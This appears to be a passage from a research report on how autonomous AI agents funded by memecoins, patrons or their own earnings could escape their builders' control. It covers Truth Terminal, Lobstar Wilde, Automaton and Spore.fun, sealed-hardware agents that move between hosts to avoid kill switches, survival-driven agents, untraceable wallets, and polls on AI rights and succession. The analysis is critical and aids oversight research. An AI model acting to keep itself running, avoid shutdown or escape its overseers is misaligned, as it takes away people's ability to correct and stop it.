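Andreessen's grant probably helped Truth Terminal more by making it famous than by inspiring its token. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) wrote in *Truth Terminal*, the web page for their podcast, that the grant "sparked Truth Terminal's ambition to launch its own token", but the bot had already described its token plan during the negotiations, before Andreessen paid.

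GOAT rose quickly. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reported that the bot's wallet had passed $500,000 within about a week of the endorsement. The Daily Dot put the total slightly lower and attributed it to Andreessen's bitcoin and donations from memecoin traders.

| Date | GOAT | Truth Terminal's wallet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, October 2024 | $4,000 market value | | Squiffs |
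| Soon after the endorsement | $19 million market value | | Squiffs |
| Mid-October 2024 | $150 million, then $225 million a day later | | Protos |
| Mid-October 2024 | Just under $300 million | Over $500,000 | Blockworks |
| 20 October 2024 | $0.52 a coin | About $1 million in GOAT | Lazar |
| 25 October 2024 | About $0.70 a coin | About $1.35 million in GOAT | Lazar |
| December 2024 | | About $37.5 million in total | All Global News |

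Lazar assumes that the bot held 1.93 million GOAT. There are about a billion coins, so at the peak market value of $1.3 billion reported by Pirate Wires, the bot's share would have been worth around $2.5 million. Most of the $37.5 million must therefore have come from other coins or later gifts. People created thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour and sent some of them to its wallet, hoping the publicity would raise the price. One of these coins, Fartcoin, reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

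The wallet is public, so anyone can look up what it holds now. Its value in December 2024 is a poor guide to what it could pay for in 2026, because memecoins can lose most of their value in a day.

### Market value and money that can be spent

A coin's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins. It can reach $300 million without buyers having put in that much, because a small purchase at a higher price raises the calculated value of every coin.

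A holder can't necessarily sell at that price either. Many memecoins trade through an automated pool that contains some of the coin and some money. In a common design, the pool sets prices so that the number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same. If the pool contains *x* coins and *y* dollars, somebody who sells *d* coins to it receives, before fees:

$$\text{proceeds} = \frac{y \, d}{x + d}$$

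Suppose a billion coins exist, and the pool contains 10 million of them and $100,000. The price is one cent, so the coin has a market value of $10 million. An agent that holds 5 per cent of the coins has $500,000 on paper. If it sells them all to the pool, it receives about $83,000, and the price falls by 97 per cent.

GOAT had far more buyers than this. Lazar thought that by late October Truth Terminal could probably sell its coins for a good part of their market value without moving the price much. But a sale might have alarmed buyers who saw the bot's promotion of the coin as a reason to own it.

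Ayrey eventually turned some of the bot's coins into money. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports that he sold the Fartcoin privately, on condition that the buyer held it "responsibly". A private sale avoids dumping a large number of coins on the public market at once.

### How speculators end up paying for an agent

A speculator's money can reach an agent in several ways. A coin's promoter may give the agent some of the coins, hoping for an endorsement, and later buyers then push up the price of what the agent holds. With some coins, a fee from every trade also goes to a wallet the creator chooses, which may be the agent's.

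The gift can cost the giver very little. The 1.93 million coins would have been worth about $8 when GOAT launched and about $37,000 when GOAT's total market value was $19 million. By 20 October they were worth $1 million. Whoever sent them did not have to give up anything close to that, and the traders who pushed up the price were buying coins for themselves.

These buyers only need to expect that they can sell the coin for more than they paid. They don't have to like the agent or hold any of the views about AI rights that people express in surveys. So, at least while memecoins are popular, money could come from many more people than would donate to an AI.

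It also makes the money unreliable. GOAT's price once plunged because somebody saw a spelling mistake in one of Truth Terminal's posts and concluded that a human was writing them, although language models make spelling mistakes too. The price recovered, but the episode shows that buyers cared whether the bot was really an AI. A rumour could therefore have cut the wallet's value without any change in the bot's costs or behaviour.

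When a coin's price collapses, the agent's holdings lose value, fewer people trade, and promoters have less reason to send gifts, so all the support from speculators can disappear at the same time. A patron who likes the agent may keep giving during a crash, and may even give more if the agent seems to be in trouble.

The danger to the agent is much smaller if its keeper sells early. A keeper who exchanges memecoins for dollars during a boom can set the proceeds aside, and a later crash won't affect them. A few weeks of speculation could then pay for an agent for years.

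Andreessen's grant came without conditions, but speculators wanted Truth Terminal to advertise their coins and pestered it constantly. According to Pirate Wires, the bot once posted about a coin after an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Another attacker hacked Ayrey and used the access to swindle buyers. An agent that relied on speculators' support would probably spend much of its time promoting coins, unless somebody like Ayrey intervened.

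### A foundation for the bot

In October 2024, Ayrey was planning to give Truth Terminal legal authority over its wallet. In January 2025, he set up a foundation that lets the bot enter contracts with the help of human custodians. Pirate Wires describes this as a step towards legal personhood and says Ayrey is "committed to the bit" of treating the bot as a sovereign entity. He told the magazine that it was the right thing to do, and that stories about treating an AI with dignity would influence how people and future models think about their relationship.

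The foundation could make the bot less dependent on Ayrey, though the bot would still depend on the foundation's custodians, who can refuse to sign a contract or pay a bill. MJ Rathbun stopped when one anonymous operator gave up on it. A foundation with its own money and several custodians could keep paying for a server after the bot's builder lost interest.

It is also unclear who benefits from the money. Truth Terminal has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey its memecoin fortune, and he hopes it will one day choose to invest in his research lab, Upward Spiral, and join the board. Ayrey trained the bot's model and supervises the process that produces its output, so such an offer is poor evidence of an independent decision. People who send money to an AI persona may be funding its builder.

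### The coins that failed

Truth Terminal is famous because it became rich. Lazar mentions Fi, another AI account on X, which had a coin launched in its honour shortly before GOAT. Fi's coin did not take off, even though the two bots talked to each other and the same automated promoters were active. Most of the thousands of coins that people named after Truth Terminal's jokes have also left little trace.

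The $37.5 million is therefore a poor estimate of what an agent could expect to raise. If a thousand agents each had a coin, and one made $37.5 million while the rest made nothing, the average would be $37,500, but 999 agents still couldn't pay their bills. A fair estimate would need to include the agents whose coins failed, but nobody writes profiles of them.

Truth Terminal also had advantages that a typical escaped agent would lack. A well-known billionaire had endorsed it before GOAT existed, Ayrey picked out its most interesting writing, and its jokes appeared just as traders were looking for new memes. Buyers could see that a named person was managing the wallet. A hidden agent might struggle to attract the same attention, because publicity would also help investigators find it.

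### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, speculators began to fund another agent within days of its launch. Nick Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, created a bot called Lobstar Wilde and gave it an account on X. ForkLog (2026) reports that on 20 February he gave it a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Unknown people then created a LOBSTAR memecoin, gave the bot 5 per cent of the coins and directed the trading fees to its wallet.

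Two days later, a user on X asked the bot for 4 SOL, claiming that his uncle needed treatment for tetanus. The bot sent him its entire holding of 52.4 million LOBSTAR. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that this was 1,000 times the intended amount and attributes it to a software error.

The coins' reported value ranges from $250,000 to about $442,000, but the recipient sold them for around $40,000, or 9 to 16 per cent of that value. HodlFM (2026) reports that LOBSTAR's total market value fell to about $600,000 after the sale and then rebounded to more than $8 million.

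*AI bot’s tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story* reports that the publicity helped raise the coin's price by 32 per cent, and that people on X speculated that somebody had staged the mistake to raise it. No public evidence shows whether they were right. If the transfer was genuine, Lobstar Wilde could lose its money in a way that Truth Terminal could not, because no human had to approve the payment.

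Pash was the agent's first sponsor, and he chose its goal. Nothing suggests that he had lost the ability to stop it, so Lobstar Wilde does not appear to have been a rogue agent either. But strangers were offering it an income almost immediately, without a billionaire patron or months of popular posts. The fees also gave it income that did not depend directly on the coin's price. Because sales earned fees as well as purchases, the rush to trade after the blunder may have earned the agent something even as it lost its coins.

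## Interviews and arguments: why builders make agents they may not be able to stop

Ayrey could have shut down Truth Terminal, and Pash apparently never lost the ability to stop Lobstar Wilde. Some builders want to make an agent that nobody, including themselves, can stop. This seems a strange thing to pay for, since they could no longer correct the agent's mistakes and might never see its profits. The people who attempt it give several reasons, though most have kept more control than they advertise.

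### How builders lock themselves out

The owner of an ordinary agent can rewrite its instructions, read its passwords and spend its money, because they are all on a machine the owner controls. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by running the agent in a sealed area of a processor, where neither the machine's owner nor its operating system can read or alter it. An agent that generates its passwords and wallet key there can keep them secret from everyone. The processor also produces a cryptographic proof of which program is running, so outsiders can check that the builder has not secretly replaced it.

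The developers of tee_hee_he, an agent with an X account and an Ethereum wallet, used this method. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the credentials for both stayed inside the sealed area, so no developer could act as the agent during the run. But the developers had also set a timer that would let them recover the credentials later.

A builder who doesn't know the agent's passwords may still be able to stop it, because somebody owns the sealed processor it runs on and can switch it off. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025), an interview study of people who build such agents, describes networks designed to remove this weakness. Many people rent out their hardware on these networks for tokens, and no central company runs the machines. In principle, an agent there can run for as long as it can pay, because it can move to another machine when one owner turns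 it off.

### What the builders said

Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying agents on blockchains and sealed hardware, including developers, company founders and researchers. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The team recruited participants by emailing known developers and asking interviewees to suggest others. The team also analysed ten recorded talks and panel discussions, eight of them from a 2025 summit about agents on the Ethereum blockchain.

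Hu and colleagues conclude that decentralisation, privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership drive interest in these agents. Many builders distrust systems in which one company can read the data, change the rules or close an account. They want agents that no platform can silence, and some want an agent's token holders to own it together and vote on what it does.

Trust came up most strongly as a motive in the interviews, and the builder's loss of control is part of what makes the product attractive. One developer said that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Another explained that investors trust an agent that holds its own wallet keys because no human can suddenly sell off all its coins. Suppose an agent manages a fund for a thousand strangers. A builder who has the key can run away with the money, so the strangers may prefer that only the agent has it, even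 though they then have to worry about the agent.

However, this only gives builders a reason to give up the power to spend an agent's money, not the power to stop it. The strangers might well prefer that somebody could halt the fund if the agent began to lose their savings. One interviewee seemed to want to give up some powers over his agent but keep the power to stop it. The agent ran entirely in sealed hardware, and its developers had no access to its email or Twitter account. Yet he said he needed "ultimate control over everything running inside the agent", and his company lets customers assign that control to one person, to several people jointly or to a vote.

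The interviewees had serious doubts about whether a faulty agent could be stopped. A developer at a cloud company said it was very hard to prove that an agent had shut down for good, and that a kill switch was difficult to provide inside sealed hardware unless the builder had planned for one. The creator of a social app reported that agents on it had published material that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. Another developer compared an agent that runs fully on a blockchain to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database".

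Others thought the danger was mostly still to come. A game developer agreed that an agent whose whole logic ran on a blockchain would be hard to stop without pausing the entire network, but he said most current agents stop working when someone cuts off their data or their access to a model. A manager at a finance company pointed out that the language models don't run on the blockchain and that the agents mostly interact on ordinary platforms. The model provider can therefore often stop an agent that its builder can't.

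Hu and colleagues see a dilemma. Builders remove human control because they don't trust humans, but the language model that takes over makes mistakes and is easy to manipulate. A kill switch solves part of that problem but puts a human back in charge. One interviewee suggested a compromise in which human "counselors" could veto unusual or risky actions but would otherwise leave the agent alone.

The researchers also found that many of the problems had not occurred to people before deployment. An agent may therefore become hard to stop because its builder overlooked a problem, even if the builder never wanted to let it go. Such a builder would be more like MJ Rathbun's operator, who neglected an agent, than like someone who believes in machine independence on principle.

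The interviews are much less informative about people who hide. Someone who released an agent anonymously to defraud people, or to see whether it could escape, would be very unlikely to answer a researcher's email, join a recorded call or recommend an acquaintance, and might have entirely different reasons from the people interviewed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and may lean towards people with similar backgrounds, and that this community values privacy, with many members not publishing contact details.

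At least five of the thirteen interviewees also had a reason to praise these agents, because they worked for companies that provide decentralised infrastructure and gain customers when more people deploy agents on it. The researchers may have overstated the agents' autonomy too, since they describe Truth Terminal as independently managing its account and wallet, although Ayrey vetted its posts. The study is good evidence that these motives exist among people who build in public, but thirteen interviews can't show how common each motive is, even in that group.

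### Conway's Automaton

Saving money is a more ordinary reason to want an independent agent. Christopher (2026) explains in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that an OpenClaw agent uses a paid model every time it wakes, so an owner who leaves it on overnight can face an unexpectedly large bill. An agent that paid its own bills would spare its owner this expense.

The developer Sigil Wen announced such an agent, Automaton, on 17 February 2026. Anyone can download the program. When a user first runs it, it creates a crypto wallet, gets access to the services it needs and prompts the user for a name, a first instruction and the address of its creator's wallet. It then starts working and uses stablecoins to buy servers and model use from Conway Cloud, a service run by Wen's project that requires no human account.

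A new wallet is empty, so somebody must provide the first money. The project's description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, does not state outright who does this, but the creator's tools include a command for adding funds, so the creator is probably the first sponsor in most cases. When an Automaton copies itself, the parent puts the first money into the child's wallet.

The program spends less as its balance falls. It first switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops nonessential tasks. If the balance becomes critically low, it uses the model as little as possible and looks for any way to earn money. At zero it stops, a state that Conway Research calls "dead".

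*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, points out that an agent with its own wallet "only goes bankrupt", and that anyone can reverse this with a small amount of money.

The creator writes the Automaton's first instruction, can read its logs and has the right to inspect every change it makes to its own code. The agent can rewrite most of that code while running. It can't edit a file of three laws, which tell it never to harm people, to earn its living through honest work and never to deceive anyone. The first law takes priority over survival, so an Automaton is supposed to stop running rather than cheat somebody. But an agent that can't edit the laws can still break them, because language models don't always follow their instructions.

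The commands listed for creators cover the agent's status, logs and funds, but none stops it. A creator who runs the program on their own computer can still close it. The people who run Conway Cloud can presumably shut down the agents they host. An Automaton that depends on Conway Cloud alone would therefore be fairly easy to stop, even if it earned enough to support itself.

In an interview on 19 February, two days after the announcement, Wen estimated how many agents were running. TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), reports his claim that thousands of Automatons were checking GitHub for new versions. He also said that he was loading $1,000 of server credit at a time, that the agents used it up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards to keep up.

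These claims do not establish that thousands of agents were active. Requests to GitHub are a poor measure of active agents, because one installation can send many requests and a user may start several agents and soon abandon them. The server credit is also consistent with a smaller number. Conway Research prices a cheap server at $5, so 200 agents renting one server each would use up $1,000. Christopher wrote the next day that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

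The credit cards raise the question of who was paying. If the agents bought the servers from Wen with money they had earned, he was reselling them. If he gave the credit away, he was sponsoring agents that were meant to run without a sponsor. If the agents paid with stablecoins supplied by their creators, they had many small sponsors. The summary does not make clear which of these was true, and it may have been a mixture.

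TBPN Digest notes that Wen was vague about which agents made money. He explained that an agent with a profitable strategy would keep quiet about it, just as a human trader would. His explanation is reasonable, but he would also have had little to report if hardly any agents were profitable, and he expected most of them to fail.

Wen defended the project partly on safety grounds, arguing that it was better to build autonomous AI in the open, where people could watch it develop, than in private. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. Christopher, who reports this objection, is also uneasy about making survival an agent's goal when some models already go to some lengths to avoid being switched off. He still wants more experiments of this kind, in controlled settings.

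### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong of Phala Network, a cloud computing project that uses sealed hardware, created Spore.fun as an experiment in evolution. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) compares it to a "hunger games" for AI agents. It had four main rules:

- Each agent began by issuing its own memecoin.
- An agent could produce two children once all its coins together had a value of $500,000 at the latest price.
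- People who held the parent's coins voted on the children's character and purpose.
- If the value of an agent's coins fell for two weeks, the server stopped running it.

Evolution normally needs some test of fitness. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out that Spore.fun's agents faced real markets and competed for attention online, rather than taking a fixed test. An agent therefore did well if people bought its coin, whether or not it did anything useful.

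A few buyers could have a large effect on this test. Suppose a billion coins exist, and an automated trading pool contains 100 million of them and $10,000. Each coin costs a hundredth of a cent, so all the coins together are worth $100,000 on paper. If the pool keeps the number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars constant, its dollars must rise by a factor of √5 for the price to rise fivefold:

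$$\$10{,}000 \times (\sqrt{5} - 1) \approx \$12{,}400$$

A single enthusiast could buy about $12,400 of the agent's coin and raise the coin's paper value to $500,000, which would earn the agent two children. The purchase would not give the children a reliable income, so they would have to attract their own buyers.

One developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues said that his team had added the two-week rule as a kill switch. The team had therefore kept the power to stop agents that it presented as sovereign. The switch depended on the price of an agent's coin rather than the agent's conduct, so it would have stopped a harmless agent whose followers lost interest, while an agent that swindled people could have kept running as long as its coin was popular.

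The same developer said people manipulated an agent by filling its Twitter feed with messages about "Betty's token" until it believed it owned the coin. Truth Terminal had received similar messages in bulk, but Ayrey could discard the results. An agent without such a filter is easier to deceive, and its sponsors may be paying for an agent that other people control.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* includes a diagram of three generations of agents from 2024, which suggests that some did reproduce. It is unclear how many others did, how many the two-week rule shut down, or whether any are still running. Few may have lasted, since they depended on their coins. Qu and colleagues consider such agents fragile because most have no income except from memecoins.

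### Whether it can pay to lose control

Builders who want money have good reason to keep control of their agents, because an agent they no longer control may stop earning for them. Criminals who want a dependable tool do too. This is an obvious objection to the idea that many people will launch agents and then give up control of them.

Qu and colleagues reply that the main danger to a profitable agent comes from companies other than its builder. A platform may suspend the agent's account, a model provider may limit its requests, and either company may change its own rules. An agent that has its own money and runs with several hosts can better survive these disruptions, so it may earn more in the long run.

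This explains why a builder would want an agent to be independent of platforms, but not why they would also give up their own control. A builder could run ten copies across five hosts and keep every key. They would be just as well protected if one host closed an account, and they could still repair the copies or withdraw the profits.

Giving up control makes commercial sense mainly where the builder's access is a problem. That access may put off customers who fear theft, as the interviewees suggested, and it is a target for attackers, as the hack of Ayrey showed. A court can also order a builder to use a kill switch if one exists. Avoiding such an order would appeal most to people who expect to break the law.

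Qu and colleagues also argue that some builders are running an experiment rather than seeking a profit. They compare these builders with the creators of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and GNU, a free operating system. The comparison supports the idea that people will build important systems without expecting to make money. It is less convincing as evidence that builders will walk away from their systems, since only Bitcoin's creator stayed anonymous and disappeared, while the founders of the Web and GNU worked on them openly for many years.

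Researchers who study artificial life provide better evidence. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes a program that the researchers ran on an Ethereum test network in 2022. The program used no language model, but they hoped it would be a first step towards an agent that "lives for itself, not as a tool for humans". *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a system that copies itself onto rented servers and pays for them in real bitcoin. The paper presents it as the first self-replicating agent to obtain physical infrastructure through a commercial market.

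An experimenter may be content to pay once and watch what happens. This makes an agent cheap to launch but does not keep it running. At Bollinger and colleagues' figure of $75 a day for a very active agent, a $500 gift would last less than a week if the agent had no income. After that, the agent would need another sponsor, even if its builder firmly believed in its independence.

### Three ways to divide the earnings

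The choice becomes clearer once an agent starts to copy itself, because the builder must decide who gets the copies' earnings.

The copies can keep the money in independent wallets, pool it in a wallet shared with the builder, or keep private wallets and pay the builder a tax. In Qu and colleagues' version, a copy pays the tax only once its private balance passes a set threshold.

Suppose ten copies each earn $90 a day and cost $75 a day to run, for a total profit of $150 a day. Suppose also that each copy owes a fifth of its profit in tax, payable once it has saved $500.

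| Arrangement | Builder's possible income | Money the builder can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Independent wallets | Nothing | None |
| Shared wallet | $150 a day | All of it |
| Taxed wallets | $30 a day, after about five weeks | Only the tax already collected |

Only the shared wallet lets the builder stop profitable copies by taking their money. Under the taxed arrangement, the builder would receive money from each copy and could empty the wallet that collects it, but each copy would still have its $500 and its daily income.

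A shared wallet also helps the copies. If one can't pay its bills, the others' profits can cover them, whereas a copy with its own wallet has only its own savings. A builder who wants the whole group to last may therefore prefer a shared wallet, even though it also makes the group easiest to stop.

All this assumes that the copies make a profit. If each earned only $60 a day, the ten together would lose $150 a day, and someone would have to cover the loss, whichever arrangement the builder had chosen. A builder who covered it could shut down the whole group by stopping payment, even if every copy had an independent wallet, unless a patron took over. The wallet arrangement doesn't determine who can cut off funding until the agents no longer need sponsors.

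### Whether the law would deter builders

Qu and colleagues doubt that legal liability will prevent people from releasing these agents. They argue that liability works best against an identifiable owner who remains responsible, but an agent may keep running after its owner has left. People who act out of curiosity, ideology or malice may not worry much about the law, especially if an agent is cheap to launch.

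They cite Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as evidence. Both are weak examples, because Ayrey and Tong put their names to their projects, Ayrey kept a veto and Spore.fun had a kill switch. The two cases show that the law did not prevent public experiments with partly independent agents, but not how a builder would behave if a court were likely to hold them responsible for an agent they had deliberately made impossible to stop.

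At least some builders think about liability. One developer in Hu and colleagues' study discussed an agent linked to a coin that somebody else had launched. He said his team could still keep the agent running or end it, "so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". This was his own understanding of the law, not a ruling.

If builders believe that their responsibility depends on their control over an agent, the threat of liability may lead less scrupulous ones to give up control as early as possible so that they have a better defence, though a cautious builder might instead add a kill switch and watch the agent closely. Prosecutors in the Tornado Cash case emphasised the developers' continuing work, which could also encourage builders to give up control early. A rule that also held people responsible for releasing an agent with no way to stop it would remove this advantage.

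In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss product liability claims against the developers of an AI chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Qu and colleagues cite the decision as an example of the law holding developers, not software, to account. But the ruling only allowed the claims to proceed, and it concerned an identifiable company with a commercial product. It did not settle who would be liable if a hobbyist built an agent on another company's model, released it and then abandoned it.

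The victim would also have to find the hobbyist. Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that most blockchains record every payment publicly but identify the parties only by their wallet addresses. Investigators have their best chance of linking an address to a name when someone exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because many exchanges must identify their customers. But some exchanges do this badly, and services such as Tornado Cash can make payments harder to trace.

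Liability should deter builders who want a profit more than those who want an experiment, because taking a profit makes a builder easier to trace. A builder who takes a share of the earnings leaves a trail of regular payments and must eventually spend or exchange the money. One who gives each copy an independent wallet and takes nothing leaves much less of a trail, perhaps only the first payment. So the builders who are hardest to trace may also be those who have given up the power to stop their agents.

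Hu and colleagues note that punishing the person who launched an agent does not by itself stop the program. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds, or require it to carry insurance. Seizure could stop an agent that runs on its own savings, but it would achieve little against one that has no money and whose patron pays the server bill directly. In that case, the patron's monthly payments would give investigators a more recent trail than the builder's first payment.

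## Surveys and stated beliefs: AI rights, AI succession and the wish for destruction

Some people might pay to run an agent out of conviction, whether or not they built it. They might believe that AI systems deserve freedom, that AI should succeed humanity, or that existing society, or humanity itself, ought to end. Many people express similar views in polls. But the best-known arguments for AI rights and AI succession are not arguments for releasing agents, and the standard survey questions about destruction do not mention AI.

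### AI rights

The case for AI rights usually starts from sentience, the capacity to have feelings or experiences. If an AI system is sentient, deleting it or forcing it to work may wrong it. Someone who believes a particular agent is sentient therefore has a reason to pay to keep it running.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Richard Sutton argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and warned against holding AI agents in an inferior status. Sutton is a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards). His argument is about how society should treat such systems and includes no call to fund one that has escaped.

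The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has tracked American opinion since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The latest published results come from November and December 2024, when it surveyed 1,099 adults in a sample that matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17 per cent believed sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45 per cent did not and 38 per cent were unsure. The 2023 figure for belief was 19 per cent, according to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024). The margin of error is about two percentage points, so belief in sentient AI may not have changed. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025 but gives no results.

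More people support rights for a sentient AI than believe that one exists. In the 2023 data, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 38 per cent of respondents backed legal rights for sentient AI. A respondent can support those rights and still think that no present agent qualifies.

The method of counting also raises the figures. Pauketat and colleagues count people who only "somewhat agree" and leave those who choose "no opinion" out of the total. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question, 304 agree and 200 have no opinion. The reported agreement would be 38 per cent, although only 30 per cent of respondents agreed.

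Sympathy for sentient AI also goes together with opposition to creating it. Support for banning its development rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. The paper that gives the 38 per cent figure for legal rights reports higher support for a ban in 2023, at 69 per cent, perhaps because it draws on two surveys from that year. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7 per cent of them wanted both legal rights for sentient AI and a ban on developing it. The Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety* reports that moral concern for AIs and expectations of harm from them both increased between 2021 and 2023. Someone who both pities and fears AI systems is unlikely to pay for a rogue agent.

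The results depend partly on who answers. The institute put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Only 11 per cent thought sentient AI existed, and 57 per cent supported the ban. The two samples differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions.

About 64 per cent of people on Prolific had held a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29 per cent of the representative sample, yet the Prolific group expressed less moral concern for AI. Once the researchers took the choice of sample into account, exposure to AI went with more moral concern, so the gap between the samples does not show that familiarity makes people less sympathetic. The variables they measured did not explain most of the gap.

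There are other reasons not to put much weight on these opinions. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* reports that a similar Sentience Institute survey, on factory farming, failed to replicate. It also describes a 2020 experiment on legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property and go to court. Of the participants who had opposed personhood for AI, 16.6 per cent changed their minds after a prompt about other non-human holders of that status, such as corporations. Probably few people would spend money on an opinion that changes so easily.

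Organised groups ask for much less than release. The Sentience Institute wants society to settle its norms about digital minds early, and it asks supporters to fund research. Users attached to a particular model have campaigned for its maker to keep it available. Proposals for legal personhood require action by courts or legislatures. A supporter can back all of these without paying an agent's bills, and a rogue agent that harmed people would make each of them harder to achieve.

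### AI succession

Belief in AI succession is the view that AI will or should replace humans as the main intelligence on Earth. It differs from belief in AI rights, since someone who supports AI rights may want humans and free AI systems to live side by side indefinitely.

Some supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) hold a version of this view. The movement's founder, Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He says in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", meaning it would not matter whether future minds ran on brains or computers. He describes a physical tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy, and he wants to follow it. He also argues that restrictions on technology slow progress by reducing variety.

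Not all accelerationists accept this. In the comments on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post about whether the movement would tolerate human extinction, one person wrote that the substrate might matter quite a bit and that capturing ever more energy was not the greatest good. Another criticized the post for relying on critics' accounts of Beff's beliefs. Support for faster AI progress is therefore weak evidence of whether a person wants humans replaced.

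Sutton's case for succession does not depend on loyalty to any movement. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he set it out in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
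4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. He encourages people to see this as a positive move from life that copies itself without understanding how it works to designed intelligence.

The last step looks the weakest, because the most intelligent people do not reliably hold the most power in human societies, although a much larger gap in intelligence might make more difference. Patel accepted all four steps but objected that succession could take very different forms, some of them terrible. He thought people should try to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach and warned against feeling entitled to control the future, but he agreed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

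This gives a potential sponsor little reason to pay. If succession is inevitable, another month of computing for one agent will not bring it about. Releasing an agent that nobody can stop also imposes a change on everyone who did not agree to it, which conflicts with Sutton's condition. Sutton comes closer to a case for loose agents in *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, where he opposes centralised control based on fear and calls for decentralised cooperation. However, cooperation between many people and AI systems is different from letting an agent run with nobody in charge.

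Daniel Faggella's phrase "worthy successor" emphasizes the quality of the replacement. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode of his podcast with Sutton as guest, Faggella says the series is about how people should define and create such a successor. Someone who takes the word "worthy" seriously would have to judge an agent before helping it. They would have no reason to fund an agent just because it had escaped, and a crude one that ran scams might discredit the idea.

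For accelerationists, investing in a technology company is also a more obvious use of money than running a rogue agent. Mother Jones describes e/acc supporters as believing that faster profit-driven innovation is a moral good. Verdon himself founded Extropic, which develops computing hardware for generative AI. It raised $14.1 million, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic account of the movement. At Bollinger and colleagues' figure of $75 a day, that sum would run about 500 very active agents for a year, but the investors expected a stake in the company in return.

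Accelerationists also have a tactical reason to avoid rogue agents, because a serious incident could lead to the restrictions they oppose. A few may still be drawn to them, since some people who favour acceleration enjoy backing odd projects, as the attention around Andreessen's grant to Truth Terminal showed. Beff's argument that restrictions suppress variety could also persuade a reader that an unsupervised agent is a useful experiment, but that reader would be extending the argument, and Beff's own career suggests that he favours building companies.

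Polls do not measure support for succession directly. The polling company Public First found that 23 per cent of Americans thought it was a good idea to try to create a superintelligence, while 44 per cent had not known that leading AI companies were trying. Some of the 23 per cent presumably want a superintelligence that cures diseases and obeys people.

Beliefnet reports that 41 per cent of young American voters in a survey supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy, and 35 per cent would let one control the world's largest militaries. In the military question, the stated purpose was to reduce deaths from war, so respondents were asked to imagine an AI that served human interests. A voter could agree because they distrust politicians, and still want humans to remain on Earth and be better governed. Neither poll surveyed AI researchers.

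### The wish for destruction

Political scientists have studied the wish to tear society down in much more detail than the wish for AI succession. *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) defines the Need for Chaos as "a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures". It traces this need to a combination of personality and circumstance. People who want high status and are prepared to dominate others to get it may see disorder as a way to rise if they feel that society has pushed them to the margins.

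The researchers ran eight surveys with 10,921 people in the United States between 2018 and 2022. They measured the Need for Chaos with seven statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In a sample of 1,004 adults, the average was about 2 out of 7, or 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people rejected the statements, but a minority scored much higher.

In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put the same statements to 12,250 people in four countries. Using latent profile analysis, which groups respondents with similar patterns of answers, they found four groups. The table gives each group's average rating.

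| Statement, in shortened form | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I get a kick out of natural disasters abroad | 1.15 | 2.06 | 3.54 | 6.05 |
| I fantasise about a disaster that leaves a few people to start again | 1.30 | 3.48 | 3.70 | 6.09 |
| Society should burn to the ground | 1.20 | 3.90 | 3.69 | 6.11 |
| I think of our institutions, "just let them all burn" | 1.80 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 5.90 |
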